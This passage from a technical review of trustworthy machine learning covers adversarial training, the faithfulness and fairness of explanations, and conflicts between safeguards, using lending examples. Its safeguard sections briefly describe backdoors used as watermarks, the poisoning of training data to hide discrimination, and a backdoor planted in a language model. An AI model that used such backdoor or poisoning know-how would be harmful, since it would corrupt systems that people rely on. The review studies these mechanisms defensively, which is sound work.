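The sparsity comes from the form of the attack. The damage from an ℓ∞ attack grows with the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in Moayeri and colleagues' linear regression, or of the slopes in a network. Adversarial training therefore works roughly like adding ε times this sum to the loss. Each unit of slope adds the same penalty however little the feature helps, so weak features are no longer worth using. Suppose a linear model has four uncorrelated features on the same scale, and standard training gives them weights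 of 0.80, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. If the loss is half the squared error, a penalty of 0.15 per unit of weight changes them to 0.65, 0.15, 0 and 0. The Gini coefficient of the weights rises from 0.49 to 0.66.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, training approaches a classifier that has the lowest possible average loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises the average sum of slopes plus a measure of complexity. The theorem concerns a training problem that matches adversarial training exactly only for some losses, and it holds in the limit as ε approaches zero, so it cannot predict how sparse the saliency maps of a deep network trained at ε = 8/255 will be.

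The simplification seems to happen inside the model as well as in the picture. A network shows *superposition* when it stores more features than it has dimensions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) studied this in toy models whose useful and fragile features were known in advance. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the fragile features, even in settings where the standard model kept them all.

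#### Reliance on too few features

Too much sparsity can make a model fragile. Duan, Chen and colleagues found in *Inequality Phenomenon in l∞-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats* (2023) that a few features dominate the predictions of ℓ∞-adversarially trained models, and more so as the perturbation limit ε grows. These models make mistakes when noise or a patch covers those features.

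Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, tried to spread the reliance out again. During adversarial training, they rewarded the model for input gradients that pointed in the same direction as a standard model's. The reward ignored the gradients' length, so they could stay small. The table shows the results on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

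| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.3% | 0% | 0.54 |
| Adversarial | 70.7% | 33.3% | 0.93 |
| Adversarial, with gradient distillation | 72.2% | 31.2% | 0.69 |

Adding noise to the most heavily weighted pixels made the adversarially trained model wrong on about 70% of images. Distillation reduced this to about 10%. It also reduced the rate of errors caused by covering important regions, from 41% to 24%. With or without distillation, the sum of the model's slopes was about 2% of the standard model's, so a model can have small slopes without depending on so few pixels.

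The harm depends on the data. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training raised the Gini coefficient only from 0.53 to 0.67, and the adversarially trained model withstood this noise better than the standard one. Chen and colleagues suspect the low resolution of the images explains the difference.

A cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful to the model. On ImageNet-100, disturbing the pixels highlighted in the adversarially trained model's sparse map broke its predictions, which suggests that the map was largely right about what the model used. But the test is imperfect, because this model was also more sensitive than the standard one to noise on randomly chosen pixels. That sensitivity also means the model is fragile, even if the map is accurate.

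People's preferences can't show whether a saliency map is faithful to the model. In a study with 65 participants, Bhusal and colleagues found that people rated maps from a smoothed version of adversarial training as more sufficient and trustworthy. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, points out that looking at a map cannot establish its faithfulness. It cites work by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that saliency methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters, so a map may look sensible whatever the model has learned. Numerical tests are better, but they depend on choices such as how many pixels to remove at a time and what to replace them with.

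### Explanations when inputs or populations change

A gradient-based explanation can change completely while the prediction stays the same, because the prediction depends on the score's value and the gradient depends on its slope. Suppose a lender scores applicants by the larger of their rescaled income and rescaled savings, a rule that a small neural network can compute exactly, and approves scores of 0.70 or more. An applicant with an income of 0.61 and savings of 0.60 scores 0.61, and the gradient puts all the weight on income. If savings rise to 0.62, the score rises by only 0.01 and the lender still refuses the loan, but all the weight moves to savings. The first explanation would lead the applicant to look for a better-paid job, while the second would lead them to save more.

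Bhusal and colleagues derive a limit on such changes for a model that applies a smooth curve H to a weighted sum of the features:

change in gradient ≤ (largest curvature of H) · ‖w‖² · (change in input)

Here ‖w‖ is the size of the weights. The curvature at the sharp corner in the lender's rule has no such limit. Adversarial training discourages steep slopes, but a surface with gentle slopes can still have many corners.

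This may be why their stability results were mixed. Adversarial training made saliency maps more stable under random input noise but worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in an explanation with the change in the model's outputs. The table gives this measure for plain gradients, with lower values better. The last column shows results with an added layer that blurs the network's internal features.

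| Dataset | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Blurring helped, though hardly at all on CIFAR-10, and it never made explanations as stable as the standard model's. Part of the decline may come from the measure itself, because adversarial training makes the outputs move less, so the same change in an explanation counts as greater instability. The link between robustness and stable explanations is much tighter for one-layer models such as logistic regression. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proved that, for these models, adversarial training is equivalent to standard training with an added term for stable integrated gradients.

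#### Fitting an explanation to the worst shift

Some explanations are simple models that imitate a complex one. Their quality is usually measured by fidelity, the share of cases in which the imitation and the original give the same answer. An imitation can have high fidelity without being faithful to how the original reaches its answers. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who lives in the town centre, and in the lender's home region these are exactly the people with high incomes. An imitation that approves everyone with a high income has a fidelity of 100% there, although the model ignores income. In a new region where half the applicants live in the centre and, both there and elsewhere, half have high incomes, fidelity falls to 50%.

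Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, build explanations meant to survive such a shift. Their method, ROPE, leaves the original model B alone and trains the imitation E adversarially:

minimise over E: average over x of [ max over s in S of ℓ( E(x + s), B(x + s) ) ]

The shifts s in the set S are limited both in how much they change each feature and in the sum of their changes, which favours shifts in a few features. E has to match whatever B predicts for the altered case, so the right answer can change with the input, unlike in ordinary adversarial training. In the lending example, moving an applicant out of the town centre without changing their income would expose the false explanation.

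The objective also brings fidelity closer to faithfulness. Suppose E and B output numbers, and their average worst-case difference is at most e. If one feature changes by an amount that S allows, the resulting changes in the two outputs differ by at most 2e on average, because the outputs can differ by an average of up to e before the change and up to e after it.

For a linear imitation, ROPE finds the worst shift from the slope of the disagreement. If B answers only yes or no, this slope misses changes in B's answer, so the search may overlook the worst shift. For an imitation made of if-then rules, ROPE samples several shifts and counts a rule as wrong if any of them changes B's answer.

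Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on records of 31,000 defendants released on bail, 19,000 school students and 22,000 patients. Each dataset covered two places, such as two states or two school districts. The researchers used data from one place to build explanations of a neural network, then measured the explanations' fidelity in both places. The methods they compared included LIME, SHAP and MUSE. LIME fits a linear model to the network's predictions for altered copies of a single case. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory, and MUSE produces rules for the whole dataset.

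| Method | Bail: original → new place | Students: original → new place | Patients: original → new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| SHAP | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 61% → 59% | 57% → 57% | 70% → 68% |
| ROPE, a rule set for each cluster of cases | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

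The version with several rule sets had the highest fidelity everywhere. A small drop in fidelity means little by itself. The single logistic regression lost no fidelity on the student data, but it disagreed with the network on 43% of students in both places. Even the best explanation of the bail model gave the wrong answer for 23% of defendants in the new state.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME and SHAP, which explain single predictions. The test reused a few of those explanations for all nearby cases, whereas ROPE fitted each of its models to a whole cluster. Testing ROPE without the worst-case term would have shown more clearly how much that term contributes.

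Another experiment used logistic regressions as the models to be explained, so the true weights were known. When built from the other place's data, ROPE's explanations were a distance of 2.7 from the true weights, compared with 4.3 for SHAP and 4.4 for LIME. On synthetic data, ROPE's explanations before and after adding small amounts of noise were 18% to 21% more similar to each other than those of the other methods.

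### Explanations for different groups

Average fidelity can hide poor explanations for one group. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared fidelity between protected groups in four datasets. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, averaged over pairs of groups when a dataset had more than two. The decision tree in the last column imitates the network on the whole dataset.

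| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression, LIME | Neural network, LIME | Neural network, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult) | Two, by sex | 2.4 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five, by race | 1.5 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Two, by sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Two, by race | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Explanations are sometimes less faithful for an unexpected group. On the Adult data, the gap in fidelity between men and women was 20.6 points, and the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below the overall average. Because 6.9 is about a third of 20.6, the worse-served sex must make up about two thirds of the data, which means it was the men.

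These gaps also distort fairness audits. Suppose a lender's model approves 76% of group A and 53% of group B, but an imitation of the model approves 72% and 60%. An auditor who looks only at the imitation would report a demographic parity gap of 12 points instead of 23. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in the parity gap equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, which are −4 and +7 points in this example. Explanations can also be made to hide a model's unfair behaviour, so an auditor should measure fairness on the model's own decisions.

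Simpler explanations tended to be less equally faithful to the model across groups. With all features included, SHAP reproduces the model's predictions exactly, so it has no fidelity gap, but gaps appeared when it used fewer features. LIME's gaps also grew as its explanations got shorter. A lender that gives applicants only the top three reasons should therefore test that short version.

Remedies helped in some cases. Retraining LIME's local models with extra weight on the cases they got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Balancing group sizes before fitting decision trees mostly did not help. Making the original model fairer through adversarial debiasing cut the tree's fidelity gap on the bar exam data from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the gap rose from 5.8 points to 7.0 when measured by AUROC, which reflects how well the tree reproduces the model's ranking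 of people.

Explanations that reflect a model's behavior more faithfully for one group than another could lead to unequal decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a model's prediction and an explanation, and found that larger fidelity gaps between men and women produced larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. They estimate that this effect could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions a year among about 60,000 US law school applicants. The estimate is rough because the simulation's figures for how people respond to explanations came from studies of a different task.

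Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, measured fidelity, whether similar people get similar explanations, whether repeated runs agree, and how many features an explanation uses. They found a statistically significant gap between groups in 18.5% of 162 combinations of measure, method, model and dataset, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Integrated gradients had a gap in 33% of its combinations, SHAP in 30% and LIME in 11%. Each test compared averages over five random splits of the data, so a tiny but consistent difference could count as significant. A gap in the number of features may also be legitimate, since a model can actually use more features for one group.

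#### Where the gaps come from

To find the causes, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues simulated data for two groups and used LIME to explain models trained on the data (*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, 2024). The table shows the fidelity gap, in points, for neural networks trained with and without each person's group as an input.

| Simulated data | Group included | Group left out |
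|---|---|---|
| Training covers one group's full range of a key feature | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Training covers 20% of that range | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Features relate to the label moderately differently in each group | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Features relate to the label very differently in each group | 5.9 | 27.6 |

Whether to include the group therefore depends on the data. If the same features predict the same outcome in both groups, including the group only adds another source of error when training data are missing. If the relation differs between groups, a network without the group may infer the group from other features and switch abruptly between two patterns. LIME's straight line fits such a switch badly, which probably explains the gap of 27.6 points. Gaps were much smaller for logistic regression.

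Omitting a feature with a strong effect on the outcome raised the network's gap from 0.1 points to 1.6. Group size mattered less. In networks that did not take group membership as an input, the gap was 0.2 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. On the real Adult data, gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points remained even when the training set had equal numbers of men and women. A lender that finds such a gap should check for missing features and differences in how the groups repay before it collects more data on the smaller group.

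In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that all groups should not only get explanations of equal quality but also be equally able to understand them and act on them. If a lender correctly tells two applicants that it refused them because of short job tenure, the one with a permanent contract can wait a year and reapply, but the other, a seasonal worker, may never qualify.

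### Models that are readable by design

If the lender uses a scorecard, the scorecard itself is the explanation, not an approximation of the model, so fidelity is 100% for every group and in every region. A small change in income produces a proportionally small change in income's contribution to the score. Adversarial training can also shorten the scorecard, since *Concise Explanations* proved that ℓ∞ adversarial training gives sparse attributions in logistic regression.

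The scorecard may still predict badly in the new region, but its users have a better chance of seeing why. Lakkaraju and colleagues cite a pneumonia model in which experts spotted a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, which may not hold elsewhere. But people do not always catch such mistakes. Dai and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting errors, possibly because the models gave them too much information to take in.

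Scorecards suit tables of named features better than images or free text. For images and text, a concept bottleneck model is a compromise. One network converts the input into concepts that people have named, and a simple model makes the prediction from those concepts alone. Training usually requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the outcome.

Suppose a lender's network checks bank statements for three features, and a scorecard then adds 2 points for regular income, adds 2 for rent paid on time and subtracts 3 for heavy debts. Applicants need at least 2 points to get the loan. A seasonal worker with a regular income, no rent record and few debts should score 2. But the network may have learned to recognise regular income by the payment references that large employers in the lender's home region use. In a new region, it could miss this applicant's income, and the lender would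 refuse the loan on a score of 0. The explanation, "no regular income", would match the model's calculation but be false about the applicant.

A clerk who notices the mistake can correct the concept and recalculate the score. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones for a sample of new applicants also helps to diagnose a shift. If this restores accuracy, the network has failed to recognise the concepts. If accuracy stays low, the link between the concepts and repayment has changed, and the lender has to refit the scorecard. Comparing the network's errors on each concept between groups would also show whether some groups, such as seasonal workers, get false explanations more often.

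An attack can change the concepts a network predicts without changing the final decision. If a perturbation changes the prediction for regular income from "yes" to "no" and the prediction for rent paid on time from "no" to "yes", the score is still 2, but the reason for the approval is different. Adversarial training on the final decision would not penalise this change, so a lender that wants stable reasons has to penalise errors in the predicted concepts during training.

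The concepts can also carry hidden information. If the network passes on probabilities, it might score regular income at 0.99 for applicants from one district and 0.91 for equally regular earners from another. A reader would take both as "yes", but the scorecard can use the difference. Training the network and scorecard together for accurate final predictions can encourage such signals. Passing on only "yes" or "no" greatly limits them, but treats a doubtful answer like a certain one.

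## Combining safeguards that were built separately

Many teams cannot train a model to meet all their demands at once. A lender might buy an adversarially trained model, adjust its approval cut-offs to close a gap between groups, and compute explanations with a standard software library. Even if each safeguard worked when tested alone, it may expose the model to a different risk or stop another safeguard from working. *Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), which presents a software library for measuring such effects, treats these as two separate problems.

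### Side effects on other risks

*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys research on the first problem. The table lists side effects it reports among safeguards for robustness, fairness and explanation.

| Safeguard | Risk it raises | How |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Unequal accuracy | Some classes, especially rare ones, gain less protection |
| Group fairness | Altered inputs | The decision boundary moves closer to the training cases |
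| Group fairness | Corrupted training data | Attackers can craft records that widen the gap between groups |
| Explanations | Altered inputs | They reveal where the boundary lies, and an attacker can also choose the explanation that comes with the wrong answer |
| Explanations | Corrupted training data | Attackers can make explanations hide discrimination |
| Removing outliers from the training data | Discrimination | The filter mistakes members of small groups for bad data |

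The evidence for the first row compares output classes, not protected groups.

To predict side effects that nobody has studied, Duddu and colleagues look for a factor that links the safeguard to the risk. For fairness training and altered inputs, that factor is the distance between cases and the boundary. Tran and colleagues found that fairness training shortens this distance, which makes attacks easier. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge two exceptions in the table. Explanations and altered inputs share none of the listed factors. Adversarial training and discrimination share only the number of rare classes, which would predict less discrimination, but the survey found more. When Duddu and colleagues tested the method on two new side effects involving attacks on privacy, it predicted both correctly.

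### Why separate stages are not enough

The second problem is whether each safeguard still works once the others are in place. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, found that a simple rule for predicting this is wrong in some cases. The rule treats two safeguards as compatible only if they act at different stages: on the data before training, during training, or on the finished model. It misses some conflicts and rules out some combinations that work.

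Suppose a lender wants to be able to prove theft if a competitor copies its model. The lender adds training records that carry an odd mark and a false label. The model learns to give the false label whenever the mark appears, and a stolen copy will do the same. This hidden response, called a backdoor, serves as a watermark. The lender then applies adversarial training. The rule allows this combination because the two safeguards act at different stages, but adversarial training suppresses backdoors and can erase the watermark.

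The rule also excludes some pairs of safeguards that work together, such as fingerprints and explanations. A fingerprint is evidence of ownership that the owner extracts from a finished model without changing it. Explanations don't change the model either, so the two cannot interfere with each other, even though both come after training.

Duddu and colleagues conclude that safeguards conflict for two main reasons. The later safeguard may remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on, or it may overwrite the earlier one's changes. Their procedure, Def\Con, checks for both. Let A be the safeguard applied first and B the one applied second.

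1. If A and B act at the same stage, go to step 2. Otherwise, go to step 3.
2. If B changes the whole model or all the data, predict a conflict, because B can overwrite what A did. If B changes only some records or predictions, or nothing at all, predict that the pair is compatible. Stop here.
3. If A does not rely on a weakness in the model, predict that the pair is compatible and stop. If it does, as a backdoor watermark does, go to step 4.
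4. If B removes that weakness, either on purpose or as a side effect, predict a conflict. Otherwise, predict that the pair is compatible.

*Defenses at Odds* (2026) provides independent evidence for the overwriting in step 2. It tested 144 combinations of safeguards applied to language models one after another. In some, the new safeguard worked as intended but weakened an earlier one. Whether this happened depended on the model and the order of the safeguards. Each result comes from a single training run, so a particular conflict might not recur.

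#### A lender's three safeguards

For three or more safeguards, the procedure checks pairs and tries different orders within each stage. The lender with an adversarially trained network, for example, both adjusts the cut-offs and computes explanations after training. If it computes the explanations before adjusting the cut-offs, the new cut-offs then apply to every decision, so step 2 predicts a conflict. An applicant could receive reasons for a refusal that has since become an approval. If the lender adjusts the cut-offs first, the explanations change nothing and the pair passes.

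Adversarial training comes before setting the cut-offs and computing the explanations, so the procedure goes to step 3. Adversarial training also passes that step because it does not rely on a weakness. The lender should therefore train the model, then set the cut-offs, and then compute the explanations.

If the lender instead retrained the finished model with a fairness penalty, it would predict a conflict in step 2, because the second round of training can undo the first. Rivas and Frank avoided this by training for both aims at once.

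The paper's appendix states step 2 differently, predicting a conflict only if both safeguards make wholesale changes. Under that version, the lender could compute the explanations before or after setting the cut-offs. None of the experiments tested a case where the two versions give different predictions, but the version in the main text makes more sense here.

### How often the predictions were right

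Duddu and colleagues compared their procedure with the separate-stages rule on eight pairs that earlier studies had tested and on 30 new ones. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a method identifies correctly. A method that called every pair compatible would score 50%.

| Pairs | Method | Compatible pairs recognised | Conflicts recognised | Balanced accuracy |
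|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight known | Separate stages | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| Eight known | Def\Con | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| 30 new | Separate stages | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |
| 30 new | Def\Con | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| 30 new, after tuning | Def\Con | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |

Tuning raised the last figure because new settings resolved one of the conflicts that the procedure had missed.

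Duddu and colleagues used earlier studies to design the procedure, so the 90% score is not an independent test. The score also depends on a doubtful classification. The only known pair that includes group fairness combines fair training data with private training data. The procedure gets this pair right if both safeguards are classified as changing only some records, but elsewhere the paper says that such methods transform all of them. With that classification, the score would be 80%.

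The 30 new pairs are a better test, but they exclude all ten pairs in which both safeguards act during training. One of the ten combines adversarial training with a fairness penalty, perhaps the most important pair for a lender. The simple rule and Def\Con both predict a conflict for all ten. If all ten did conflict, the simple rule's score would rise from 36% to 64%, and Def\Con's score before tuning would rise from 81% to 92%.

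All five conflicts that Def\Con correctly identified among the new pairs were between a watermark and a method for removing backdoors. Sixteen of the 30 pairs include adversarial training, group fairness or explanations. Def\Con classified all 16 as compatible, including the two that Duddu and colleagues found to conflict.

### Measured results for fairness, robustness and explanations

The experiments used Fashion-MNIST and UTKFace. On UTKFace, the networks predicted whether a person was under 30, and sex was the protected attribute. All figures are averages over five runs. The first table gives results for networks that had a second safeguard as well as a fairness penalty. A network with no safeguards had an equalised odds gap of 28.1 points.

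| Second safeguard | Equalised odds gap (points) | Second safeguard's own result, alone → combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | – |
| Explanations | 12.6 | Error 0.59 → 0.16 |
| Pruning | 2.7 | Successful backdoor attacks 9% → 20% |
| Fingerprint | 7.5 | p-value below 0.05 → 0.68 |
| Watermark in predictions | 7.9 | Watermark accuracy 78% → 81% |
| Model watermark in training data | 0.0 | Watermark accuracy 100% → 99% |
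| Dataset watermark in training data | 0.0 | Detection 100% → 100% |

The fingerprint failed because its p-value did not stay below 0.05, as it must to prove ownership. None of 36 combinations of settings fixed this. Duddu and colleagues suspect that fairness training moved the decision boundary, which this fingerprint relies on.

Pruning removes parameters that seem to support a backdoor. After pruning, the backdoor's success rate averaged 20% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which fits four runs in which pruning worked and one in which it failed completely. Duddu and colleagues still counted the two safeguards as compatible. Pruning also lowered accuracy from 77% to 67%, so the smaller fairness gap may partly reflect a worse classifier.

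The two gaps of exactly zero are suspicious, because these networks were 79% accurate and the gap was zero in every run. This could be because the researchers measured the gap on watermarked images. A network that gives nearly all of those images the same label would show no gap between the sexes, however it labelled ordinary faces.

The next table shows accuracy under attack when an adversarially trained network had a second safeguard.

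| Second safeguard | Clothing | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 37.4% |
| Explanations | 79.0% | 39.3% |
| Watermark in predictions | 80.4% | 42.0% |
| Pruning | 46.0% | 0.0% |

Computing explanations leaves the network unchanged, so the differences of about two points in that row must come from variation between experiments. Pruning has a far larger effect. On faces, it removed all the robustness and raised accuracy on unaltered images from 73% to 80%, which matches the accuracy with no safeguards. Duddu and colleagues suspect that some of the same parameters support both the backdoor and robustness. No setting they tried resolved the conflict.

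Combining explanations with adversarial training is a more doubtful case. Duddu and colleagues used DeepLift, which gives each feature a weight for how much it moves the model's output away from the output for a blank image. The explanation error measures how far the sum of these weights is from the actual change in output. With adversarial training, the error fell from 0.59 to 0.15 on faces but rose from 0.12 to 0.22 on clothing, by much more than the variation between runs. Under the paper's own rule, a pair conflicts if any result on either dataset is worse than with the single safeguard, yet Duddu and colleagues counted this pair as compatible. Counting it as a conflict would lower the 86% to 81%. When they also added a watermark to the predictions, the error on clothing reached 0.96, and they again called the combination effective.

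In an independent test on CIFAR-10, *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) did find a conflict between adversarial training and explanations, mainly because the explanations got worse. It used a different explanation method, DeepSHAP, so the two studies are not directly comparable. It also confirmed the conflict between adversarial training and pruning.

The seven remaining pairs that included explanations counted as compatible, and none had a clearly higher explanation error than explanations alone. However, a low error does not mean that an explanation is faithful to the model, because the weights can add up correctly and still credit the wrong features.

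Sharma and colleagues also challenge two of the eight known results. Earlier work had found a fingerprint compatible with adversarial training and with private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record, but they found that it conflicted with both. When they replaced adversarial training with a robustness safeguard that acts after training, neither that safeguard nor the fingerprint got worse. Order within a stage also mattered. Swapping the order of a watermark and an outlier filter, both applied before adversarial training, changed how well the watermark worked by more than 5%. A lender should therefore test the exact methods it plans to use, in the same order.

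### Failures that the procedure cannot predict

The lender's three safeguards passed every step, but the new cut-offs could still make fraud easier. The procedure does not check whether safeguard B increases the risk that safeguard A is meant to reduce. Duddu and colleagues considered rejecting every pair with such a side effect, but this would rule out pairs that work, such as explanations with watermarks. The lender still has to count the defaulters within an attacker's reach, as it would after any fairness correction.

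Step 4 also requires a yes-or-no answer, but the true answer may depend on how much data is involved. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model and tried to suppress it with private training. With 67 corrupted records out of 67,349, private training cut the attack's success rate from 98.9% to 2.0%, but with 3,367 corrupted records the attack still succeeded 98.6% of the time. The one known pair that Def\Con got wrong involved a similar judgement. It predicted that private training would erase a dataset watermark, but the watermark survived because the marked records were so similar to ordinary ones.

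A prediction that safeguards are compatible applies only to each safeguard's own result on the tested data. Duddu and colleagues measured the fairness gap and accuracy under attack in separate experiments, so the size of the gap between men and women under attack is unknown. They did not test new populations, and their procedure does not predict how much accuracy a combination will lose. Most of the evidence comes from images. Only four of their 11 safeguards worked on census data, which are more like loan files. On the census data, explanations were compatible with both adversarial training and group fairness, as predicted.

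Duddu and colleagues leave out individual fairness and models that are interpretable by design. Training for individual fairness could probably be added to the procedure as a safeguard that changes the whole model during training. A scorecard is harder to fit in, because its readability comes from the type of model, not from something the lender adds at one stage. If another safeguard needs a neural network, the lender loses the scorecard, and none of the four steps would detect this.

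## Measuring every property on the same model

The experiments on combined safeguards measured the fairness gap and accuracy under attack separately. A lender needs both figures for the model it will use, along with the quality of the model's explanations and its performance in a new population. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to measure all of these together.

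They trained four types of model: logistic regression, a small neural network, random forests, and gradient boosting. The last two combine many decision trees. For seven of their eight datasets, they kept part of the data out of training to act as a new population.

| Dataset | Prediction | Training population | New population |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgages | Approval | 929,825 applications from other states | 189,806 from 11 north-eastern states |
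| Mexican household survey | Poverty | 44,672 urban households | 25,633 rural households |
| Adult census data | High income | 41,292 people from the United States | 3,930 people from other countries |
| Portuguese bank marketing | Opening a term deposit | 25,698 customers last contacted from January to August | 4,790 last contacted from September to December |
| East African survey | Having a bank account | 21,423 people in Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania | 2,101 people in Uganda |
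| US medical spending | High costs | 8,136 patients who joined the survey in 2014 | 8,737 who joined in 2015 |
| German credit | Good credit | 963 foreign workers | 37 other workers |
| Heart disease | Disease present | 297 patients | None |

They split each training population into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. They also tested each model on the new population. Then they repeated everything after reweighing the training data with the balancing weights from the lung disease example.

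They measured fairness by disparate impact, the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's, so 1 means equal rates. For explanations, they measured how well LIME's feature weights correlated with each feature's effect on the model's confidence. For robustness, they measured the average size of the smallest change that the HopSkipJump attack needed to alter a prediction. This attack uses only the model's predictions, so it also works on decision trees.

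No type of model did best on everything.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Faithfulness | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Best on 7 of 8 datasets | Usually among the worst | Often in the bottom two | Among the best |
| Random forest | Good on most datasets | Good on most datasets | Usually second | Among the best |
| Logistic regression | Fairly poor | Often good | Usually best | Fairly poor |
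| Neural network | Usually poor | Better, mainly on large datasets | Usually worst | Often worst |

Reweighing made the models much fairer, although random forests benefited less than the others. It reduced the tree-based models' accuracy only slightly, but often reduced the neural network's more. Resistance to attack tended to fall, sometimes markedly, but rose in a few cases. In the new populations, some models lost 10% to 15% of their accuracy, and both fairness and resistance to attack fell sharply. Gradient boosting kept its accuracy best but lost much of its robustness.

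Some of the lost fairness may come from differences between the populations rather than from the models. In the Adult training data, 13.9% of non-white people and 26.9% of white people had high incomes, so a model that classified everyone correctly would have a disparate impact of 0.52. Among people from other countries, the shares were 23% and 17.4%, which would raise that model's disparate impact to 1.32. On the bank data, a perfect model's disparate impact for customers under 25 would go from 1.7 to 3.0. Each group's true positive rate would have shown whether the models had started to treat one group worse.

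### Weak points in the measurements

Each robustness figure comes from 20 random records per run, and each faithfulness figure from 50. Only 3% of the bank's customers in the training population were under 25, so a sample of 20 contains fewer than one such customer on average. The study therefore cannot show whether one group was easier to attack than another.

None of the models had adversarial training. The study shows that reweighing can make an undefended model more vulnerable to attacks, but it doesn't show whether a model trained to resist attacks would stay resistant after reweighing. Singh and colleagues measured fairness and faithfulness on the new populations, but not on records altered by an attack.

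The printed formula for balanced accuracy is also not the usual one. With TP and TN for the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN for the wrong ones, the two are

printed: ½ · [ TP/(TP + FP) + TN/(TN + FN) ]

usual: ½ · [ TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP) ]

The printed formula for balanced accuracy averages how often the model's positive and negative answers are right, whereas the usual one averages the shares of actual positive and negative cases that the model classifies correctly. Suppose 936 of 1,000 mortgage applications have the label "approved", and a model rejects 10 of the other 64 and approves the remaining 990 applications. The printed formula gives 97%, while the usual one gives 58%. Gradient boosting had high accuracy but low balanced accuracy, which is what the usual formula would give for a model that rarely predicts the less common class. The mistake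 may therefore be only in the printed text.

### How many people a test needs

The new population in the German credit data consists of 30 men, 28 of whom have good credit, and 7 women, 5 of whom have good credit. A model that classified all 37 people correctly would give a positive prediction to 93% of the men and 71% of the women, a disparate impact ratio of 0.77. If it wrongly gave one more woman a positive prediction, the ratio would rise to 0.92. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so the prediction for one woman could determine whether the model passes.

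An exact 95% confidence interval for a rate of 5 in 7 runs from 29% to 96%. The true positive rate for women would depend on five people, and the false positive rate on two. Even the difference in credit between the sexes could easily be due to chance. If the four people with bad credit were spread at random among the 37, at least two of the four would be women 15% of the time.

Averaging over the five runs doesn't solve this problem, because every run used the same seven women. The study's standard errors for the new population reflect only differences between the five trained models. If all five models made the same decisions, the standard error would be zero, however few people they were tested on.

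Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning a large enough test:

n = [ (1.96 + 0.84) · (σ_A + σ_B) / (true gap − tolerated gap) ]²

Here n is the total number of people. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For an approval rate a, σ is √( a(1 − a) ). For a true positive rate, σ is √( TPR(1 − TPR)/b ), where b is the share of the group that is truly positive.

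Suppose the lender approves 76% of group A and 71% of group B, and wants to detect this 5-point gap. Then σ is 0.43 for A and 0.45 for B, and the formula gives a sample of about 2,440 people, 1,180 from A and 1,260 from B. If the lender instead takes applicants as they come, and only a tenth of them belong to B, it needs about 7,100. By the same reasoning, a test with 30 men and 7 women could reliably detect only a gap of roughly 50 points or more.

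The lender may want to show that its model is within its fairness allowance, τ. If τ is a demographic parity gap of 10 points and the true gap is 5, the lender again needs about 2,440 people, because the gap is 5 points below the limit. If the approval rates are 76% and 68%, the gap is only 2 points below the limit, and the lender needs about 15,700 people. A lender that sets a strict τ therefore needs a larger test, unless its model's gap is well below τ.

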